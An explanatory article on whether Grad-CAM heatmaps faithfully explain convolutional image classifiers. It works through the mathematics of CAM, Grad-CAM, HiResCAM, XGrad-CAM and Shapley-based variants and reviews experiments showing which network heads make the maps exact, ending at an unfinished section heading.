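# Is Grad-CAM a faithful explanation of image classifiers, and in which architectures does it fail?

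## How Grad-CAM works and what it would mean for it to be faithful

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a method for explaining the output of an image classifier. Given a photograph and a class such as "tiger cat", it produces a heatmap whose bright regions should be those that raised the network's score for that class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) presented it in *Grad-CAM* as a way to make image networks more transparent to the people who rely on them. It is still heavily used. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a 2026 systematic review, found that Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of the 76 uses of an explanation method in the studies it covered.

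A dentist or radiologist will usually take a Grad-CAM map to show which parts of the image the network used. Whether that interpretation is correct depends on how Grad-CAM builds the map and on the network's architecture.

### The parts of an image classifier

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A convolutional network passes this grid through a series of layers, most of which slide small blocks of weights, called kernels, across their input. The network learns these weights during training. At each position, the layer multiplies a kernel's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products, so the result is large where the input resembles the kernel's pattern. The grid of results is called a feature map, or channel. A layer often has hundreds of kernels, and each produces its own channel. One channel may respond to fur and another to round dark shapes.

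Between layers, the network usually replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit), and it occasionally shrinks the grids. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, an older network used in many Grad-CAM experiments, each feature map has only 14 by 14 cells. Shrinking preserves the layout of the photograph, so a cell in the upper left responds mainly to that part of the photograph.

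The head is the part of the network after the last feature maps. It turns them into one number per class, called the class score or logit. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Grad-CAM uses the scores before softmax, so the map for one class does not depend on the other classes' scores.

The head of VGG-16 has several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, with ReLUs in between. Many later networks have a much simpler head. It applies global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean, and then a single linear layer, which multiplies each mean by a weight and adds up the results.

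The gradient of the class score with respect to a value inside the network is the rate at which the score changes when that value rises slightly. If the gradient is 2, raising the value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes these gradients for a whole layer in one pass backwards from the score.

A gradient measures how the score responds to a small change in a value. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) caution in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* that this local sensitivity is not necessarily the value's causal contribution. In a purely linear head, multiplying a value by its gradient gives its exact contribution, so a value of 5 with a gradient of 2 contributes 10 to the score. In a head with ReLUs, setting that value to zero may change the score by much more than 10, or hardly at all.

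### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM grew out of an earlier method, class activation mapping or CAM, which works only with the simple head. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that global average pooling followed by one linear layer leaves the class score in a form that anyone can take apart by position. Write $A_{ij}^k$ for the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells, and $w_k^c$ for the weight that connects feature map $k$ to class $c$. Then the class score is

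$$S^c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k .$$

The second form only changes the order of the additions. Its inner sum has one value per cell, and that grid of values is the CAM heatmap:

$$L^c_{\text{CAM}}(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k .$$

So the mean of the heatmap is the class score, with no approximation anywhere. (Zhou and colleagues defined the pooling as a sum, which changes the result by a constant factor, and they set the bias, a fixed number that a linear layer normally adds to each score, to zero.)

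To produce class activation maps, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the fully connected layers from AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet, standard networks of the time, and train the altered versions further. In most cases this lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. AlexNet's top-1 error, the share of images whose highest-scoring class is wrong, rose much more, from 42.6% to 51.1%, and came back down to 44.9% only after they added two convolutional layers. A map from the altered network also explains that network, not the original one that was already in use.

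Grad-CAM leaves the head unchanged and replaces the weights $w_k^c$ with quantities that can also be computed for other heads. It first runs the image through the network once. The user picks a class $c$ and a target layer, normally the last convolutional one, and backpropagation gives the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map in that layer. From here on, the method treats everything above the target layer as if it were linear, so it does not measure how the head would respond to larger changes, such as the complete absence of a feature.

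The second step averages the gradients of each feature map over all positions, which gives one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} .$$

Averaging a channel's gradients discards information about where in the image the channel mattered and whether it raised or lowered the class score there. Suppose a feature map has two cells, both with the value 4, and the gradient is +3 in the left cell and −2 in the right. The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM assigns a value of 2 to both cells, although increasing the right cell would lower the class score. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this averaging as the method's central weakness. Their variant, HiResCAM, instead multiplies each cell's value by its own gradient.

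Next comes a weighted sum of the feature maps, followed by a ReLU:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The sum collapses hundreds of channels into a single grid, so a cell where one channel adds 6 and another subtracts 6 looks the same as a cell where every channel contributes 0. The ReLU then sets every negative total to zero, so evidence against the class never appears in the map.

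Selvaraju and colleagues justified the ReLU by arguing that negative cells probably belong to other objects. They tested the choice by drawing a box around the bright region and comparing it with a box that a person had drawn. The class or the box was wrong for 59.65% of images with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. This is a good argument for the ReLU if the aim is to find objects, but a much weaker one if the aim is to report what the network computed, because evidence that lowered the score was also part of the computation.

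The result is still a 14 by 14 grid. Software enlarges it to the size of the photograph by interpolation, which fills in smooth transitions between neighbouring cells. The soft contours of a Grad-CAM map come from this step and carry no information about the network. Enlarging the grid this way also treats each cell's value as describing the patch of image beneath it, but the cell's receptive field, the region of the image that can affect it, may be much larger.

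Finally, the software rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, which hides how strong the evidence was. If the largest value in one map is 12 and in another 0.3, both get the same bright red spot. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999 and gave "tiger cat" a probability of about $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$. The Grad-CAM maps for the cat and the dog still fell on the right animals. They took this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a class with practically no probability can get a map as sharp as the most probable class's, and a user who sees only the maps can't tell which is which. The values before rescaling do hold information about whether a class is present, and in another experiment the same researchers used a map's maximum to decide whether the class was in the picture.

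### Why the method spread

On a network with the simple CAM head, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, apart from the ReLU. The gradient there is $w_k^c/Z$ in every cell, so averaging leaves it unchanged, and rescaling the map removes the constant $1/Z$. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore called their method a generalisation of CAM, and they wrote that it works for "any CNN-based network" (CNN stands for convolutional neural network) without architectural changes or retraining. They showed maps for VGG-16, a 200-layer ResNet, and networks that write captions or answer questions about pictures.

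Grad-CAM also requires little computation, since a map takes one forward pass and a partial backward pass that stops at the target layer. Occlusion, the obvious alternative, covers one patch of the image at a time and runs the network again for each patch to record the change in the score.

Practitioners still give these reasons. *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification*, a 2026 medical imaging paper, attributes Grad-CAM's popularity to its needing no architectural modification and applying to any convolutional network with a differentiable head, meaning one through which gradients can flow. Both reasons concern whether a map can be computed, not whether it is right. For networks without the simple head that CAM requires, Grad-CAM loses CAM's exact link to the class score unless a separate argument restores it.

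The 2016 paper also introduced Guided Grad-CAM, which people often confuse with Grad-CAM. It multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, with a map from guided backpropagation. This older technique computes gradients all the way back to the pixels, but at each ReLU it sets to zero any entry that is negative in either the forward or the backward pass (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*). The product shows fine detail such as a cat's stripes, where plain Grad-CAM shows a blob. The distinction matters for the evidence because the two methods get opposite results in tests that scramble a network's weights, and several of the original user studies used the guided version.

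### Four things that go by the name of faithfulness

Selvaraju and colleagues defined faithfulness as the ability of a visualisation to accurately explain the function that the model learned. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) used a similar definition for language models and distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Neither definition includes a way to test whether an explanation is faithful, because there is no record of the network's "true" reasons to compare it with. Researchers have instead tested various other properties, four of which matter for Grad-CAM.

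The strictest sense of faithfulness is exact decomposition, in which the values in the map add up to the class score, or average to it, as they do in CAM. Wang and colleagues call this completeness and list it among the standard axioms for explanation methods. One can prove it on paper for a given architecture, but it is not enough by itself. With one score and 196 cells, infinitely many maps have the right total, including a uniform map that gives each cell the same share. CAM is convincing because its values are also the terms that the network adds together.

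A much weaker requirement is that the heatmap depend on the learned weights. If scrambling the weights leaves the heatmap unchanged, it cannot reflect what the network learned and may only trace edges in the photograph. Passing this test shows little more than that the method responds to the network in some way, and the heatmap can still highlight the wrong place.

Faithfulness can also mean that erasing a highlighted region changes the output and erasing a dark region does not. This is probably closest to what people mean when they say that a network "used" part of an image. Selvaraju and colleagues' own faithfulness test, which compares Grad-CAM with occlusion maps, is of this kind. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume that the parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption they decline to endorse. If a network can recognise a dog from either ear, its output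 may not change when one is erased, even though it used both. Wang and colleagues add that erasing pixels also damages the image, so it is hard to tell how much of a drop in the score comes from the missing evidence and how much from the damage.

Last, many papers check whether the map lies on the object by comparing it with boxes or outlines that people have drawn, which measures plausibility. Draelos and Carin mention a known case in which a classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark. A faithful map for that classifier would highlight the watermark and fail this test, while a map that highlighted the horse would pass and hide the fault the user needed to find. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that human labels encode what a model should do, whereas an explanation has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. People can't judge faithfulness by eye either, because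 anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

Grad-CAM's best-known success depended on maps that highlighted the wrong part of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and the maps showed it relying on faces and hairstyles. Scoring the maps by their overlap with the object would have counted this against them. The training images turned out to be heavily skewed by gender. After the researchers added images of male nurses and female doctors, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%, which gives some independent support for what the maps had shown.

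An explanation can have some of the four properties without the others, and even two tests of the same property can give conflicting results. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on handwritten digits pasted over photographs and scored three explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, with two established faithfulness measures. A plain gradient map came first on one measure and last on the other. So the claim that Grad-CAM is faithful means little unless we know which test was used.

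Calling Grad-CAM faithful also means little without naming the network. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, and they think the usual practice of refuting methods by counterexample is unproductive. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. That approach suits Grad-CAM because much of what it discards depends on the network's head. The averaging step loses no information when the head is global average pooling followed by one linear layer, but it can reverse the sign of the evidence with other heads.

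## What the mathematics guarantees, and for which networks

For some networks, we can prove exactly what a Grad-CAM map contains, and the proof depends mainly on the head. Most convolutional classifiers use one of three designs: the CAM head, a multi-layer head like VGG-16's, or a flattened head. A flattened head skips the pooling, puts every cell of every feature map into one long list, and feeds it to a single linear layer. The results below apply to maps from the last convolutional layer, before the final ReLU.

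### Global average pooling and one linear layer

With a CAM head, Grad-CAM's map is the CAM map divided by $Z$, so its values add up to the class score minus the linear layer's bias, if it has one. The bias is the same for every image and isn't tied to any location.

Each cell's Grad-CAM value is also correct individually. Setting every channel to zero at one cell of the feature maps changes the score by exactly that cell's value, whatever the other cells contain, and zeroing several cells changes it by the sum of their values. This doesn't apply directly to pixels, because each cell has a large receptive field.

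Draelos and Carin name ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as networks with this head. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are therefore interchangeable at the last convolutional layer of an unmodified ResNet. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, proved that their own XGrad-CAM also coincides with CAM here, as does Ablation-CAM, which weights each feature map by how far the score falls when that map is set to zero. LayerCAM loses the guarantee because it sets negative gradients to zero before it multiplies. This leaves out every channel that counts against the class, so its total is too high whenever those channels are active.

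Grad-CAM's own final ReLU causes a similar problem. Suppose three cells have the values 5, 3 and −6 and the bias is zero. The score is 2, but the displayed map shows only the 5 and the 3, which add up to 8. Anyone who wants the exact split has to plot the negative values as well.

The guarantee also applies to a single class score, not to the network's choice between classes. A patch of fur that adds 5 to both the "tiger cat" and "boxer" scores is bright in both maps but doesn't affect which score is higher. For a CAM head, subtracting one map from the other cancels such shared contributions exactly, and the resulting map sums to the difference between the two scores, apart from the biases.

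### Flattened feature maps and one linear layer

A flattened head has a separate weight for every cell of every feature map, so fur in the upper left can count differently from fur in the lower right. Writing $w_{k,ij}^c$ for these weights and $b^c$ for the bias, the class score is

$$S^c = b^c + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_{k,ij}^c A_{ij}^k .$$

The gradient with respect to $A_{ij}^k$ is now $w_{k,ij}^c$, which varies from cell to cell. HiResCAM multiplies each value by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

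$$L^c_{\text{HiResCAM}}(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\,A_{ij}^k = \sum_k w_{k,ij}^c A_{ij}^k .$$

These are the terms that the linear layer adds together, which completes the proof. Draelos and Carin compare it to linear regression, where the natural explanation of a prediction $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is the pair of products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$.

Grad-CAM replaces all the weights of a channel with their average. For example, suppose a single 2 by 2 feature map has the value 4 at the top left and bottom right and 0 in the other two cells. The weights are 1 at the top left, −0.5 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, and there is no bias. The score is 4 × 1 + 4 × (−0.5) = 2. HiResCAM gives the two corners 4 and −2, which add up to the score. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 0.125 and gives each corner 4 × 0.125 = 0.5. It marks both corners as equally good evidence, although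 one raised the score and the other lowered it, and its total is 1 instead of 2.

The table also shows what happens when only the bottom-right weight changes.

| Bottom-right weight | Class score | Grad-CAM, each corner | HiResCAM, top left | HiResCAM, bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | −2 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| −2 | −4 | −1 | 4 | −8 |

With a weight of 0, the bottom-right cell has no effect on the score, but Grad-CAM marks it as strongly as the top-left cell, which produced the entire score. With a weight of −2, both Grad-CAM values are negative, so the final ReLU leaves an empty map, even though the top-left cell still contributes 4 to the score.

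For each channel, Grad-CAM's total differs from the true total by $Z$ times the covariance, across cells, between the channel's values and its weights. The total is therefore correct if the values and weights are uncorrelated. Training presumably tends to correlate them, since a flattened head classifies better when it weights a channel heavily in the places where its activity is informative. Even a correct total would not put the evidence in the right cells. As Draelos and Carin point out, each channel's part of a Grad-CAM map can only copy the feature map's pattern or invert it as a whole.

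To measure the error in trained networks, Draelos and Carin used PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 classes of object. They altered a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 so that each ended in a flattened head, because Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would have given identical maps with the original heads. They computed the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between each explanation and the locations the network had used. Grad-CAM's mean distance per class ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both in the ResNet. Airplanes also had the largest distance in the DenseNet, at 2.80. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class in both networks.

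HiResCAM's distance of zero follows from a definition and is not an experimental finding. Draelos and Carin define the locations used as the products of weights and feature values, which are the HiResCAM map itself, so the distance would be zero for any network with this head, even an untrained one. The definition is reasonable for a linear head because the layer adds up these products. Grad-CAM's distances do show that, in trained networks, averaging changes the map noticeably and by very different amounts for different classes. These distances don't apply to a standard ResNet or DenseNet.

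Draelos and Carin also show chest CT scans in which a network had predicted lung abnormalities. The HiResCAM maps highlighted the lungs, while the Grad-CAM maps highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map would conclude that the network had looked at the wrong organ. These are selected examples, so we can't infer from them how often this happens.

### Several layers after the feature maps

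Draelos and Carin acknowledge that neither method has a guarantee for a multi-layer head. They knew of no gradient-based method guaranteed to highlight only the locations that an arbitrary convolutional network uses. For sensitive applications, they recommend choosing either a network with a CAM head and explaining it with CAM, or a network that ends in one fully connected layer and explaining it with HiResCAM.

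Part of the argument for flattened heads does survive. A ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so for one particular image a head of linear layers and ReLUs behaves like a single linear layer. Fu and colleagues proved the corresponding identity for networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU:

$$S^c = \sum_k\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}A_{ij}^k + \epsilon .$$

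The first part is the sum of the HiResCAM map. The remainder $\epsilon$ is the sum of the biases of all the later layers, each multiplied by the gradient of the score at the point where the bias is added. $\epsilon$ changes from image to image because the image determines which ReLUs are active, unlike the single bias of a linear head, which is fixed.

For the same reason, the individual products no longer measure what each cell contributed. Suppose a head computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 6)$ from two cells, $a$ and $b$, both equal to 4. The score is 2 and both gradients are 1, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both assign 4 to each cell. The map adds up to 8, four times the score, and $\epsilon$ is −6. Setting either cell to zero would make the ReLU's input negative and reduce the score to 0, a drop of 2 rather than 4. The error comes from treating a nonlinear head as linear, not from averaging, since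 the two gradients are equal. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged this approximation when they described Grad-CAM's weights as a "partial linearization" of the later layers.

Some networks follow global average pooling with several layers. The score then depends on each feature map only through its mean, so the gradient is again the same in all of the map's cells and averaging doesn't change it. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same result for these networks, but both still treat the later layers as linear. The exact split therefore requires global average pooling followed by a single linear layer.

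### Saturation

When a score has saturated, a small change in a feature can leave it unchanged even though removing the feature would lower it. For example, a head that computes $5 - \text{ReLU}(5 - a - b)$ from two cells with values $a$ and $b$ gives a score that rises with $a + b$ until it reaches 5 and then stays there. If both cells are at 4, the score is 5 and both gradients are zero, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce empty maps. Yet removing one cell would lower the score to 4, and removing both would lower it to 0.

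Researchers call this saturation. It violates sensitivity, a common axiom for explanation methods. As *IS-CAM* (2020) states it, if an input and a baseline differ only in one feature and get different predictions, that feature must receive some credit. In the example, changing $a$ from 0 to 4 raises the score from 4 to 5, but $a$ receives no credit.

One remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of inputs between a baseline and the actual input. If both cells rise together from 0 to 4, their gradients are 1 for the first five eighths of the way and 0 afterwards. The average gradient is 5/8, so each cell gets 4 × 5/8 = 2.5, and the total is 5, as it should be. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) replaces the gradients in Grad-CAM with similar terms, on the grounds that plain gradients underestimate how sensitive the output is to the features. This requires computing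 many gradients instead of one.

Even this doesn't fully describe the head. Removing either cell alone lowers the score by 1, but removing both lowers it by 5, so no pair of numbers, one per cell, can match all three removals. Values of 1 and 1 match the single removals but add up to only 2, while values of 2.5 and 2.5 add up to 5 but overstate the effect of each single removal. Any heatmap of a nonlinear head involves a choice of this sort.

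Saturation also occurs in the softmax, which is a good reason to compute Grad-CAM from the class score and not from the probability. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, worked out how the two maps are related. Let $E_k$ be the map for the score of class $k$ before the final ReLU, and $p^k$ the probability of that class. Up to a constant factor, the map for the probability of class $c$ is

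$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p^c\sum_{k\neq c}p^k\,(E_c - E_k).$$

Each bracket subtracts the map of another class, so a region that supports the cat and the dog equally cancels out. In one of Cai's examples, the map for the "tiger cat" score wrongly highlighted a boxer dog, and the map for the probability did not. But as $p^c$ approaches 1, all the other probabilities approach 0 and the map fades. ResNet-18 gave a photograph of an axolotl a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, and the score map highlighted the animal but the probability map did not. Cai therefore proposes explaining the sum of the class score and the logarithm of the probability, which keeps some of the subtraction without the fading.

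### The axioms behind XGrad-CAM

Fu and colleagues asked why Grad-CAM should weight a feature map by its average gradient, and tried to derive the weights from two stated requirements instead. The first is a much stricter version of sensitivity than the one above. The values that a feature map adds to the heatmap must sum to the exact drop in the class score when that feature map is set to zero. The second, conservation, requires the whole heatmap to sum to the class score. For a multi-layer head the two can conflict, as the saturated example shows if $a$ and $b$ are two feature maps instead of two cells, so the researchers looked for weights that come as close as possible to satisfying both.

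They used the identity for ReLU networks to rewrite the two requirements and then dropped two terms that they could not control. One is the remainder $\epsilon$. The other describes how the removal of one feature map changes what the others contribute, for instance by closing a ReLU. What remains has a simple solution:

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j}\frac{A_{ij}^k}{\sum_{i',j'}A_{i'j'}^k}\,\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}.$$

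This is still an average of the gradients, but it weights each cell's gradient by the feature map's value there, so cells where the map is zero don't count. Each channel's total then equals the sum over all cells of gradient times value, as in HiResCAM.

The derivation is accurate only to the extent that the two terms it omits are small. Fu and colleagues checked them on 1,000 images in five networks, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-101. Both terms were small on average in the last spatial layer but large in earlier layers, so the justification doesn't extend to those earlier layers. It also doesn't cover networks with smooth activation functions or with gates that multiply one feature by another, because the identity assumes that the ReLU is the only nonlinearity.

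They also measured how badly each method violates the two axioms in VGG-16, using the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An error of 0 means the axiom holds exactly.

| Method | Sensitivity error | Conservation error |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.313 | 0.303 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0 | 0.145 |

On average, the sum of a Grad-CAM map differed from the class score by about 30% of the score's size. For XGrad-CAM, the difference is the remainder $\epsilon$, which was about 5%. Most of Grad-CAM's error in this network therefore comes from averaging the gradients, not from the biases of the later layers. Saturation seems fairly mild when only one feature map is missing, since gradients times values predicted the drop in the score with an error of 8.5% (sensitivity column). This result doesn't show what happens when a whole region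 of the image is missing and many feature maps change at once. Ablation-CAM illustrates the conflict between the axioms in practice. It measures each drop directly and so satisfies sensitivity by construction, but its conservation error is nearly three times XGrad-CAM's.

XGrad-CAM corrects the map's total but not how that total is distributed across positions. In the 2 by 2 example, the two active cells count equally, so the weight is the average of 1 and −0.5, or 0.25. Each active cell gets 1 and the map adds up to the correct score of 2, but the cell that lowered the score still looks like evidence for the class. Any method that gives each feature map a single weight has this limitation.

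Fu and colleagues concede that gradient-based CAM methods generally break two other axioms. Continuity requires nearly identical images with nearly identical outputs to get nearly identical maps, but gradients can change abruptly between such images. Implementation invariance requires two networks that give the same output for every input to get the same map. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of one chosen layer, so its maps can differ if the networks compute their outputs differently.

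### The Shapley-value account

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint project among the players. Imagine that the players join one at a time in random order. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the proceeds rise when that player joins. It is the only division that satisfies four axioms:

- A player who never changes the result gets nothing (the dummy axiom).
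- Players who always have the same effect get the same share.
- The shares add up to the total.
- If two games are added together, each player's shares are added too.

Cai applies this to Grad-CAM by treating each cell position as a player that contributes the values of all channels at that position. The proceeds for a set of players are the network's output when those positions keep their values and the rest are set to zero. An exact calculation would need the output for every possible set of positions, which is about $10^{59}$ sets for a 14 by 14 grid.

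Cai avoids this with a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the network's output $U$ with a straight-line approximation around the complete feature maps:

$$U(X_S) \approx U(X_D) + U'(X_D)\,(X_S - X_D).$$

Here $X_D$ contains all positions, $X_S$ contains only those in the set $S$, and $U'$ is the gradient. In this approximation, adding position $j$ changes the output by the sum over channels of gradient times value, whichever positions are already present. There is therefore no need to average over orders, and the result is the HiResCAM map. Grad-CAM first averages the gradients across positions, so it may lose the Shapley property. It keeps the property when the target layer comes directly before global average pooling, because the gradients are then already equal across positions.

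The linear approximation is the weak point of Cai's argument, because a Shapley value depends on what the network does when most positions are missing, far from the point where Cai takes the gradient. For a head with a single linear layer, the approximation is exact and the theorem adds an independent justification for HiResCAM. For a multi-layer head, HiResCAM gives the correct Shapley values of the linear approximation, which may describe the network poorly. In the saturated example, whichever cell joins first adds 4 and the other adds 1, so the true Shapley values are 2.5 each, but the approximation gives 0 for both.

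Cai defends averaging by arguing that gradients can be noisy or vanish, while feature maps reliably preserve the layout of the image, so relying more on the feature maps may give a better picture. This heuristic is plausible, but the theorem does not support it.

A second method, ShapleyCAM, adds the next term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for curvature and requires one more backward pass. This gives limited help with saturation. If a head has only linear layers and ReLUs, its class score is piecewise linear, so the curvature is zero within each piece. ShapleyCAM's correction is nonzero for such a head only because Cai applies it to the class score plus the logarithm of the probability, and the softmax is curved. On ResNet-50, ShapleyCAM raised a composite measure of heatmap quality only slightly, from 78.64 to 78.77, across all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

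Setting missing positions to zero is one choice of baseline. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues, 2021) studied networks that judge how similar two images are, and filled missing positions with values from a background image instead. When the method was used to explain why two pictures of guitar players were similar, it highlighted the guitar. With a picture of a guitar alone as the background, it highlighted the player. Both results are valid Shapley values, but each explains the similarity relative to a different baseline. An exact split of a class score is likewise exact only relative to a baseline, which for CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM is a feature map full of zeros.

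Hamilton and colleagues also showed that Grad-CAM equals integrated gradients with a single sample, taken at the actual image, only if the gradient of each channel is the same at every position. Otherwise it violates the dummy axiom, as it did in the 2 by 2 example when it marked the bottom-right corner even though the weight there was 0. They recommend replacing Grad-CAM with integrated gradients on the feature maps, which they consider more principled, in both classifiers and image search. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) found the violation in trained networks too, with positive scores in a part of the image that the network could not use.

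## Networks built so that the right answer is known

In an ordinary trained network, nobody knows exactly which parts of a photograph produced the class score. If a heatmap highlights the background, Grad-CAM may be wrong, or the network may have used the background. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a network in which they know what affects the score. One way is to cut the connections from part of the image to the score, so that any highlighting there is an error. Another is to add a feature, such as a watermark, to the training images and arrange the labels so that the network can predict them only by using it. A faithful map should highlight that feature.

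Cutting connections exposes false highlights, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the map is right. Planting a feature exposes both false highlights and evidence that the map misses.

### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues cut the connections from the lower part of the image, first in a mathematical model and then in a trained network. The model has one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small block of cells) and a flattened head with one linear layer. They set to zero every weight that links the lower half of the pooled feature maps to the score. The kernels and the remaining weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$, as in a network before training. If the layer has more than 20 channels, the expected Grad-CAM value at a cell satisfies

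$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{Grad-CAM}}(i,j)\big] \;\geq\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert_2 .$$

Here $V$ is the number of channels, $h \times w$ is the size of the feature maps before pooling, and $h' \times w'$ is their size afterwards. The last factor is the square root of the summed squared pixel values in $m$, the image patch the cell responds to. It is zero only if the patch is entirely black. With 20 channels or fewer, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the theorem gives no information.

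The bound is the same in both halves of the image, because Grad-CAM gives each channel a single averaged weight. The zeros from the lower half only make that weight smaller. So, on average, Grad-CAM highlights any part of the image that isn't black.

This average over many random networks is less informative about any single one. The random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the sum at an unused cell is negative about half the time, and the final ReLU sets it to zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify studying untrained networks by citing work in which networks often stay close to their initial weights during training. They also tested a trained network.

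For this test, the researchers modified VGG-16. They removed the last max-pooling layer, which left feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, and permanently set to zero the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of cells to the first fully connected layer. Those nine rows correspond to the bottom 144 of the image's 224 rows of pixels, but many of those pixels can still affect the score because they also lie in the receptive fields of cells higher up. Only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, have no influence on the score. The researchers call this region the dead zone.

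The masked network still classified ImageNet validation images well. Its top-5 accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the mask, and its top-1 accuracy was 66.5%, compared with 71.5%. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the small loss to ImageNet photographs usually showing the object in the centre.

They then made two sets of 100 images, each with one image for each of 100 animal classes. Every image has one animal in the usable part and another of the same class in the dead zone. For the first set, they joined the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. For the second, they used an image generator to produce pictures of one animal on top of another, then cropped them so that the lower animal was mostly in the dead zone. Repeating the class makes the test demanding because the channels that respond to the upper animal are likely to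 respond to the lower one too.

The measure is the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squared values) of the map inside the dead zone, divided by the L2 norm of the whole map. The table shows this ratio multiplied by 100, and a perfect method would score 0. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (2025), by the same researchers, added the result for Opti-CAM, which searches for the best channel weights for each image. The row for a uniform map was calculated for comparison.

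| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Uniform map | 49 | 49 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM scored between 18.5 and 21.0. Every method with a nonzero error gives each channel a single weight for the whole image. HiResCAM's error is zero by definition, because the gradient is zero in every cell that the mask cuts off. This doesn't show that HiResCAM is accurate in the rest of the image, where its accuracy isn't guaranteed because this network's head has multiple layers.

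Reading these scores as percentages of the map makes them look worse than they are, because each is the square root of the fraction of the map's squared intensity that lies in the dead zone, multiplied by 100. A uniform map has 24% of its squared intensity there and would score about 49, while a score of 22.7 corresponds to only about 5%. Grad-CAM therefore puts much less brightness in the dead zone than a map that ignores the network would, though the amount varies a lot between images (22.7 ± 13.4 for the joined photographs). EigenCAM, which takes the dominant pattern in the feature maps without using the class score, does slightly worse than a uniform map.

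However, the measure leaves out some of Grad-CAM's errors. It counts only brightness in the dead zone, which covers fewer than four of the nine rows of cells that the mask cuts off. Grad-CAM can also highlight the other cut-off cells, whose own values never reach the head.

### Why the result doesn't apply to an ordinary ResNet

The theorem covers a head with one linear layer, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that this has been the dominant design since ResNet. But ResNet has the CAM head, which has no separate weights for the lower half that could be set to zero.

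Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave ResNet-like networks to future work, but the proof for the CAM head already rules out this error at the last convolutional layer. The masked network is evidence about heads that treat positions differently, such as VGG-16's. It is an extreme example, because an ordinary VGG-16 isn't built or trained to ignore the bottom of every image.

### Grids with cells that cannot affect the score

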